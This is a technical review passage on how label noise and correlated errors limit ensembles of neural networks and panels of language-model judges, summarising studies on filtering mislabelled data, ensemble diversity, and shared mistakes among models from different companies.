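A large neural network can eventually fit every label in its training data, even labels assigned at random, but it usually fits the correct ones first. Many correctly labelled examples share the same pattern, so a training step on one also improves the fit to others. A randomly mislabelled example has little in common with the other examples with its label, so the network has to memorise it separately.

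Köhler, Autenrieth and Beluch (2019), in *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels*, observed both stages on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels reassigned to random classes. After about 15 epochs (passes through the training data), the network predicted the true class of 80% of the mislabelled images. By the end of training it reproduced all of their wrong labels. The second stage can greatly reduce test accuracy. When Lee and Chung randomised 60% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 98.5% during ordinary training and fell to 55.9% by the end.

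Stopping training early is the obvious response, but it may also make a network miss rare patterns that are real. In *Using Under-trained Deep Ensembles to Learn Under Extreme Label Noise*, Nikolaidis, Plagemann and colleagues (2021) tried to make up for this with a large ensemble. They trained 100 networks for only four epochs, each on a random two-thirds of the data, and had each network vote on the remaining third. About 33 networks therefore voted on each example, and none of them had seen its label. With full-size resamples, most members would have trained on that label. They then used the vote shares as soft labels to train a new network, giving more weight to examples with a clear winner.

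The table compares the new network with one trained on the noisy labels for 200 epochs. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and the "misreading" noise swaps digits that people tend to confuse, such as 3 with 5, 8 or 9.

| Dataset and label noise | Accuracy with noisy labels | Accuracy with the ensemble's labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50% random | 63.9% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, 45% moved to the next digit | 56.1% | 95.0% |
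| MNIST, 45% misreading | 63.3% | 94.9% |
| SVHN, 50% random | 59.3% | 87.7% |
| SVHN, 45% moved to the next digit | 52.3% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, 45% misreading | 61.2% | 77.6% |

These gains combine the effects of early stopping and the ensemble, because the comparison network trained for 200 epochs and so had time to memorise the wrong labels. The misreading noise is also less realistic than it sounds, because it depends only on the digit, not on the handwriting. A clear 3 is as likely to be labelled an 8 as a smudged one.

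Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested labels from a real person. After seeing ten labelled examples, someone without medical training marked which minutes of sleep recordings contained apnea, a pause or reduction in breathing. The person's labels matched the expert labels on 94% of minutes with a nasal airflow sensor, 85.5% with a belt around the abdomen and 74.5% with an oxygen sensor. In all three cases, the ensemble's labels improved the final model's kappa, a score that corrects agreement for chance. The gain was smallest for the airflow sensor, from 0.838 to 0.860, and largest for the oxygen sensor, from 0.588 to 0.743. It is encouraging that these errors were not artificial, but they came from one person and a small part of one dataset.

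### Finding mislabelled examples

Lee and Chung used an ensemble to choose which labels to trust. A network's loss on an example is low when the network already predicts the given label, so early in training a low loss suggests that the label is correct. If 40% of the labels are wrong, each network keeps the 60% of examples with the lowest loss, and the networks then train only on the examples they all keep. This method, which they call *ensemble consensus filtering*, requires an estimate of the noise rate.

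On CIFAR-10 with 60% random noise, ordinary training ended at an accuracy of 41.9%. Filtering with one network raised this to 74.0%, and requiring agreement among separately trained networks raised it to 79.6%. Most of the improvement came from filtering, and the ensemble added 5.6 points. Snapshots of one network taken after each epoch did slightly better, at 80.4%, and took less compute to train. Stricter agreement can lower accuracy. When an example had to pass the filter in every epoch so far, accuracy fell to 71.6% because the filter discarded too many correct labels.

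When members learn an example can also indicate whether its label is correct. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, found that separately trained networks learn correctly labelled images in roughly the same order and at the same pace, but memorise mislabelled ones at different times. They scored each training image by how often the networks predicted its given label, averaged over all networks and epochs. A low score means the networks learned the label late, or some learned it much later than others. They fitted two overlapping distributions to the scores and treated images in the lower one as mislabelled.

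How much the ensemble adds depends on the noise. With 40% random noise on CIFAR-10, one network identified the wrong labels as well as ten did. With 10% class-dependent noise, the F1 score rose from 0.36 for one network to 0.81 for ten. F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. Discarding the flagged images also helped. At 40% random noise, a network trained on the remaining images reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 94.1% when the researchers removed exactly the mislabeled images.

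Naturally occurring errors were harder to find. In Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs, earlier researchers estimated that about 38% of the labels were wrong. Shwartz and colleagues' method estimated 17%, and filtering raised accuracy only from 69% to 70.8%. On a set of animal photographs with about 8% noise, the method estimated the rate almost exactly, but accuracy rose by just one point.

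Automatically finding and correcting wrong labels may not improve accuracy, even when the noise is random. Köhler and colleagues combined an ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that repeated predictions differ. In CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, over 90% of the labels were wrong among the tenth of training images with the most uncertain predictions. They replaced the labels of these images with the network's predictions, retrained, and repeated the process. The number of wrong labels fell from 20,000 to 10,773, but accuracy also fell, from 77.5% to 76.7%. When they used the true labels instead, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 84.7%. They explain the difference by suggesting that the network could correct labels only for images it could already classify, while harder images, from which it had more to learn, kept their wrong labels.

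Without dropout, the ensemble's uncertainty identified wrong labels well for only an epoch or two, then quickly became less reliable. Once every member has memorised a wrong label, they all agree on it, so the ensemble's uncertainty no longer flags it.

### What averaging and filtering leave behind

In a standard deep ensemble, every network trains long enough to memorise the same wrong labels. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based Reliable Learning under Dual Noises*, measured how much accuracy this loses on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. An ensemble of five networks reached 79.1% accuracy with clean labels, but its best accuracy during training was 60.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped at random.

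The ensemble still did better than a single network. With 20% of the labels flipped and 30% of the images blurred or otherwise degraded, the ensemble reached 66.5% accuracy and a single network 57.8%, a much larger gap than the two points on clean data. Cui, Yue and colleagues conclude that ensembles overfit less but can still suffer from bias in the noisy data. Their label noise was random, so the experiment shows how five networks can learn the same random errors but does not test systematic ones. The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by ignoring any label to which the ensemble gave a very low probability and training the networks to agree on those images instead, which raised accuracy at 40% label noise to 70.8%.

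Lee and Chung's semantic noise more closely resembles the errors of weak supervisors, which depend on the content of the question, as Burns and colleagues observed of weak models. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with consensus filtering by snapshots.

| Label noise | Ordinary training | Consensus filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 79.5% | 88.2% | 8.7 |
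| 20% moved to the next class | 79.2% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| 20% semantic | 81.3% | 84.5% | 3.2 |
| 40% moved to the next class | 57.5% | 86.4% | 28.9 |
| 40% semantic | 71.6% | 75.5% | 3.9 |

Semantic noise did less damage to ordinary training, but filtering could undo far less of it. Lee and Chung attribute this to the strong correlation between the wrong labels. If many unusual cats are labeled "dog", a network can learn them as a group early in training, its loss on them falls, and the filter keeps them. Part of the difference may also arise because semantic noise affects the most ambiguous images, so even a perfect filter would leave few examples of them to learn from.

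Early stopping can make a systematic error worse. Nikolaidis and colleagues warn that under-trained networks fail when most labels in some region of the data give the same wrong class, because the networks learn simple patterns first and the error is then the simple pattern. Their examples are an annotator who has misunderstood a basic sign of a disease and software whose rules do not suit a particular patient. They regard these as flaws in the labelling method that need a different kind of correction.

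## What makes ensemble members err differently

Averaging removes only the errors that members do not share, so an ensemble's gain depends on what its builder varies between members. The table lists the main options, starting with those that leave members with the most in common.

| What differs between members | Errors this can make different | Errors the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the examples, random start | Accidents of a single training run | Whatever the model type, data and labels lead every run to learn |
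| Resample of the data | Errors that hang on a few examples, such as an isolated wrong label | Patterns that recur across the dataset, including systematic noise |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | Errors from fitting the labels too closely or too loosely | Blind spots of the model type and the data |
| Architecture | Errors that come from how one design processes its input | Misleading patterns in the data and labels |
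| Pretraining | Gaps and habits acquired before training on the task | Errors in the task's own data and labels, and in any text that the pretraining sets have in common |
| Training examples | Misleading patterns peculiar to one collection | Mistakes that the labellers make in every collection |
| Source of the labels | One labeller's own mistakes | Mistakes common to all labellers |

The order shows which errors a change can affect, but not how much the change will reduce their correlation. Two annotators who follow the same faulty guidelines will share many mistakes, and commercial language models from different companies also share many.

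Only a new source of labels changes the label errors themselves. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* that a mislabelled image is more likely to be labelled as a related class than as a random one. Their example is the Appenzeller and the Entlebucher, two dog breeds that look much alike. If the annotators confuse these breeds, adding an annotator who knows dogs could help more than adding ten networks trained on the same labels.

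### Why a new random start is often enough

Changing only the random initialization works well for neural networks because training from different starting points usually leads to different solutions. These can have almost the same accuracy and still make different mistakes.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compares networks trained from different initial weights with variations on a single trained network. The variations included checkpoints saved during one training run, copies with the final weights moved in random directions, and networks with weights drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. Many of these variations had quite different weights from the original network but gave similar predictions.

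In one test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown images of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. For each method, the test used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities of five sampled networks differed from one another. This divergence is zero when all the predictions are identical.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
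| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution along five main directions of recent training | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution for each weight separately | 0.034 |

Members trained from separate starts diverged about two and a half times as much as those produced by the best alternative. They also gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement on ordinary test images, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. The explanation in *Deep Ensembles* is still the standard one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, repeats it and adds that five members are common in practice, with diminishing returns beyond that.

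Fort and colleagues also varied the random starting weights and the order of the examples separately. Each added some disagreement, but the starting weights added more. The order mattered more at high learning rates, where each step changes the weights more. On graphics processors, tiny differences in arithmetic made two runs diverge even when the starting weights and the order were the same.

Separate initializations do not make errors independent, however. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of images correctly among ten classes. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the networks would disagree on the 18% of images where exactly one was right and on eight ninths of the 1% where both were wrong, for a total of 18.9%. The networks in the experiments disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicts.

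Greater divergence on unfamiliar images is not always more useful. When Lee and Chung filtered out wrong labels using agreement between networks, snapshots from one training run did slightly better than separate networks.

Still, copies of one trained network are a risky substitute for separately trained networks. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa, 2025) tried to save compute by training one parent network and then briefly retraining ten copies. Because ordinary retraining would leave the copies too similar, the method first adds random noise to each copy's weights. On CIFAR-100 with the VGG16 architecture, the copies reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for ten separately trained networks. With EfficientNetB0, the copies reached 72.8%, compared with 77.8% for the separate networks and 72.0% for a single network, so copying lost nearly all of the ensemble's benefit.

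### Why bagging often fails to help neural networks

Bagging trains each member on a resample that lacks about 37% of the distinct examples, so members tend to be less accurate than if trained on the full set. Bagging helps only if the members' errors become different enough to make up for this lost accuracy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why bagging suits decision trees better than neural networks. Suppose bagging raises each member's error variance from 1 to 1.15 and gives the members an error correlation of 0.5. The average of five bagged members then has an error variance of 0.69. Without bagging, five trees grown by the same fixed procedure would be identical and their average would have a variance of 1, so bagging helps considerably. Five neural networks already differ because they start from different random weights. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 without bagging,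 their average has a variance of 0.68, so bagging makes it slightly worse.

Bagging can help in larger ensembles. With the same numbers, it leaves the variance unchanged at seven networks and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.58 at a hundred. This fits a remark by Fort and colleagues, who cite earlier experiments in which resampling hurt neural networks and mention small ensembles as an example. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) concludes more broadly, from work by Stefan Lee, Jeremy Nixon and their co-authors, that methods such as bagging, which sacrifice members' accuracy for diversity, usually do harm in deep networks.

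Most of this evidence comes from datasets with fairly clean labels, where leaving out an example usually means losing a correct label. When many labels are wrong, leaving out examples also has a benefit, as in the experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, because a network cannot memorise a wrong label it was not trained on.

### When more disagreement makes an ensemble worse

Abe and colleagues use a more general version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, which also covers cross-entropy:

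ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity.

Diversity here means the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. It is zero if all members predict the same probabilities. Making members disagree more can increase the ensemble's loss if it raises their average loss by more than it raises diversity.

To find out which effect is larger, Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on image datasets. They added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded agreement between members, and tried four versions. One version used the variance of the probabilities that members gave to the correct class.

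Penalising agreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, accuracy fell from 71.5% without the penalty to 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one. Rewarding agreement had roughly the opposite effect, hurting 56% of the small-network ensembles and leaving 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

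The penalty's effect depends on how many predictions are already correct. Suppose three members each give the right class a probability of 0.98. The ensemble's loss is −ln 0.98, or 0.02. If the penalty pushes one member down to 0.50, diversity rises from zero to 0.05, but the average member loss rises from 0.02 to 0.24, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.20. When every member is confident and right, any disagreement is harmful. Most predictions by large networks are of this kind, whereas small networks make more errors and uncertain predictions that disagreement might improve.

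Ideally, the penalty would affect only wrong predictions, but that would require identifying the errors in advance. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images the penalty had affected most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified the majority correctly.

Ensembles of large networks that predict numbers are an exception and can benefit from the penalty. One member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, whereas two classifiers that both give the correct class too little probability cannot offset each other.

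Using different architectures can add diversity without making the members less accurate. Abe and colleagues built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar performance. These did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members performed equally well. But the best ensembles usually consisted of the strongest networks, even though these made very similar predictions, so choosing the most accurate models would work better than choosing the most varied. By contrast, in random forests, which combine decision trees, the best ensemble was also the most diverse.

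This advice assumes that people can identify the most accurate models, as they can on a benchmark with known answers. It may fail for weak supervisors if the only labels available for comparing them contain the same systematic errors as their training labels. The model that reproduces those errors most closely would then look the most accurate.

### The ratio of disagreement to error

Someone who has trained one or two models may want to know whether a larger ensemble would be worth the cost. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, show that the answer depends on how often members disagree relative to how often they are wrong. They define two quantities:

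improvement = (average member error − error of the majority vote) / average member error

disagreement–error ratio = average disagreement / average member error

Average disagreement is the share of examples on which two randomly drawn members predict different classes. In a small ensemble, the two draws can pick the same member, which counts as agreement. For a task with K classes, they prove that

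ratio ≥ improvement ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] × ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

With two classes, the lower limit is the ratio minus one. If members are wrong on 10% of examples and two members disagree on 6%, the ratio is 0.6, so voting can remove at most 60% of the errors and the vote is wrong on at least 4% of examples. If they disagree on 14%, the ratio is 1.4, so voting removes at least 40% of the errors and the vote is wrong on at most 6%.

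The upper limit holds because voting corrects a member's mistake only where the member disagrees with the majority, and on average members disagree with the majority no more often than with each other. The lower limit requires a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. This condition closely resembles the jury theorem's requirement that, for any margin, accuracy is above 50% by that margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. Most of the ensembles they tested met the competence condition.

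The ratio is closely related to error correlation. With two classes, members disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Dividing by p gives

ratio = 2(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

The ratio drops below 1 when the correlation exceeds 0.44 for members with 90% accuracy, or 0.29 for members with 70% accuracy. The errors of weak supervisors must therefore be less correlated than those of strong ones to keep the ratio above 1.

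Voting can still be worthwhile below that point. The nine supervisors with a shared blind spot on 20% of items have a ratio of about 0.52, and their vote makes a third fewer errors than the average member. The ratio compares the vote with the average member, not the best one.

Theisen and colleagues tested the relationship on image, text, medical and chemical data. In six of eight settings, the improvement rose almost linearly with the ratio (correlation of at least 0.96). In the other two, the correlation was about 0.8. But the slope depended on the type of model, so the ratio alone does not predict the exact improvement.

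They also found that the ratio tended to be highest around the smallest size at which models could fit every training label, and to fall in larger models, often to below 1. Decision trees kept a high ratio because a tree stops growing once it fits its training data.

The experiment closest to language-model supervisors used 25 copies of BERT, a language model released in 2018, each pretrained from a different random start. Theisen and colleagues fine-tuned all 25 on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The ratio was below 1 on every task and voting brought little improvement, although the members differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with even more in common, and in experiments with reward models they made weaker ensembles. BERT is tiny by current standards and the tasks had short, fixed answers, so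 the result is only a rough guide to how newer models behave when they write or judge long texts.

Label quality also affects how much members' errors differ. GLUE and the image datasets have mostly correct labels, and large networks that fit correct labels make few errors, so they have little room to disagree. In tests by Cui, Yue and colleagues, an ensemble's advantage over a single network was much larger on noisy data than on clean data. Ensembling large models may therefore help more under noisy supervision than results on clean benchmarks suggest, at least when the noise is random.

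### Training members to disagree where the labels leave the rule open

Penalizing agreement does harm when it pushes members apart on examples that have a clear answer. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train members to fit the labelled data and to differ from one another on separate unlabelled data. Their method is meant for cases where several rules fit the labels equally well.

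One example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal fits all of the labels, and so does a rule based only on the background. The unlabelled photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass.

| Photograph | Labelled examples | Animal rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
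| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | None | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | None | Camel | Cow |

A standard deep ensemble may not find both rules. Networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits, and starting from different random weights does not remove this tendency. If the background is easier to recognise than the animal, all members may rely on it and confidently label a cow on sand as a camel.

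Lee and colleagues use a single network with several outputs, called heads, which act as the members. The training loss has three parts:

loss = label loss of each head + λ₁ × mutual information between each pair of heads + λ₂ × imbalance of each head.

The label loss is calculated on the labelled photographs and the mutual information on the unlabelled ones. Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's answer helps to predict another's. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, knowing the animal rule's answer does not help to predict the background rule's, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads would have a mutual information of one bit, as would two heads that always gave opposite answers. Lee and colleagues use mutual information instead of simply maximising disagreement because a head could disagree by reversing the other's answers without using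 a different feature. The imbalance term discourages heads from giving nearly every unlabelled photograph the same answer. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

Once the heads differ, a few correct labels can be enough to choose between them. The method picks the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, has a person label them, and keeps the most accurate head. In the example, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough. Averaging the heads would not help here, because on the disputed photographs one head is right and the other is wrong.

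The main test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In the labelled data, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The score was the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to rely on the bird. Training two heads to differ and then choosing between them gave 82.4%.

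The method does less well when the misleading feature usually, but not always, coincides with the label. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, while a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong reached 81.1%. The second method needed group labels to tune its settings, however, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

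The unlabelled data must also contain enough cases that separate the possible rules. If 90% of the photographs showed cows on grass or camels on sand, the animal and background rules would agree 90% of the time, and their mutual information would be about 0.53 bits. The penalty would then push the heads to disagree on photographs where both rules are right, which is the same kind of damage that Abe and colleagues found.

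With weak supervisors, a more basic requirement is that the correct rule fits the labels. Suppose the annotators had labelled cows on sand as camels. A rule based on the background would fit these labels perfectly and a rule based on the animal would not, so the label loss would push every head away from the correct rule. Training for disagreement could not recover that rule without labels from someone who can identify the cows correctly.

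## How independent language models are as supervisors

A panel of language models from different companies makes more varied mistakes than copies of one model, as expected from their differences in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning, but the errors still overlap heavily. In the tests below that measured an effective number of judges, panels of 9 and of 32 models were each equivalent to about two independent judges.

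### Nine judges on the same 1,000 items

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as the truth. The 1,000 pairs included equal shares with low, medium and high disagreement among the labellers.

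The correlation of 0.391 is an average over all 36 pairs of judges, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. To estimate how independent judges would have scored, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook one label for another on easy, medium and hard items separately, then simulated votes in which each judge made errors at those rates independently of the others. The simulated vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real one. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

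Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, a second set of sentence pairs; on AlphaNLI, where the judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation; and on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

| Test | Effective number | Majority vote | Best judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
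| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preferences (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number on the original items. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the vote's accuracy to 69.2%.

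Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for models from the same company and about 0.39 for models from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing any one of six judges made the vote more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points.

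In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same three ChaosNLI tasks and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the full spread of human labels, which matters when people reasonably disagree. On the three tasks, the panel did this about as accurately as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that even an unlimited panel of similar models would match at most four people.

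Replacing the majority vote with other aggregation methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and inferring each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent judges. Weighting judges by their error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

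Kohli estimates that ten people have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the ChaosNLI tasks, about twice that of the nine models. This comparison favours people because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing from the same pool of 100 labels whose majority defined the correct answer. When there are two options, most people in the pool therefore cannot be wrong about any item. If most of them shared a mistake, it would count as the correct answer, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

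### How often models choose the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, judges who get it wrong can choose different answers, which affects the vote. Suppose four of nine judges choose the right answer to a four-option question. The right answer wins if the other five split 2–2–1 among the wrong options, but loses if they all choose the same one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. They compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, so that two accurate models wouldn't count as similar just because both are usually right. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair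 chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, where questions have four options, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance, so the pattern did not depend on closely related pairs, such as two Llama models that agreed on 97% of their joint errors. In a regression on the four-option questions, the estimated agreement was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a company added only two percentage points on these questions and about seven on the other leaderboard.

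Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that estimates, for each question, how often wrong answers from the other models in the pool coincide. This removes the effect of tempting options, but it also removes mistakes that all the models share, which harm an ensemble most.

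Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy differently. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, and they would choose the same wrong answer in a third of those joint errors, or 3% of questions. They would therefore agree on 52% of questions by chance. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is the 24 points above chance divided by the 48 points possible, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly favor different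 options still count as partly agreeing.

One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On the two benchmarks it used, more accurate models were more similar. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

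Shared mistakes also affect a single supervisor, because a judge tends to approve errors that it would make itself. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after accounting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that strong students gain more from weak supervisors when the two make different errors.

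The studies by Kim and Goel appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which peer-reviews its papers. The other studies in this section are preprints, and several have a single author.

### Repeated samples and different models

The easiest way to get several answers to a question is to ask one model repeatedly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, or about 350 answers per model per question. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate a hundred times too high has an error of 2.

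A model's error on a question can be split into its mean error, which all of its answers share, and the deviations of its individual answers from that mean. The deviations were almost uncorrelated, as expected from independent sampling, but the mean error accounted for about 91% of the error variance in the median model. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 answers with independent errors. Averaging the thirty reduced a typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

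Different models shared less error, but still a great deal. Two models' mean errors correlated at 0.83 on average. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but removing this tendency still left correlations between 0.60 and 0.69. Single answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, which would make thirty such models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

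Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than that of teams built from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team built only from the most accurate model. Raising the sampling temperature made the answers more varied but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. When the models read one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers fell by 93%, while the error shared within each team stayed about the same. The models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so newer ones may behave differently.

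*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* uses larger models to compare repeated samples from one model with answers from different models. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated samples from the best model, and an average correlation of 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. When each ensemble combined three answers, the mixed ensemble was 2.7 points more accurate on average. In mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was two points and not statistically significant.

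The benefit of voting depended on the models being about equally good. Across all trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote on a hard benchmark was on average ten points less accurate than the trio's best model, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

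At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of four-option questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know these answers but that a vote cannot recover them.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compares language models' results on 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model was right on each question when the options were given, but all the models were wrong on the same ten questions (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so mistakes the graders shared could have affected that count.

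A program checked the answers of 67 language models to 330 mathematics questions, and all the models failed on the same 17 (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No method that selects one of the models' answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on this set. A correctly calibrated statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% of questions. In a programming test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems. An ensemble may therefore have more blind spots in open-ended work than its multiple-choice results suggest.

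### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Question difficulty seems to explain only a small part of why models fail together. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. This would have preserved the correlation if difficulty explained it, but the correlation fell from 0.391 to about 0.06. Even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.67. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

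Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model, because a question that most people find easy may be hard for every model. The vote loses just as much accuracy whether the models share a gap in knowledge or a bias, but the remedies may differ. Kohli found some evidence of a bias in the items that all nine judges got wrong, where 51% of the main confusions involved labelling a pair "contradiction", although this was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

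In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For each event, the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, so the errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common.

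Suppose half of the events happen and two forecasters choose random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both errors, and each forecast adds a variance of 1/12 of its own. The correlation is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

almost as high as for the three models. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work, but this is a fair comparison only if the errors were measured in the same way on similar events. A clearer sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

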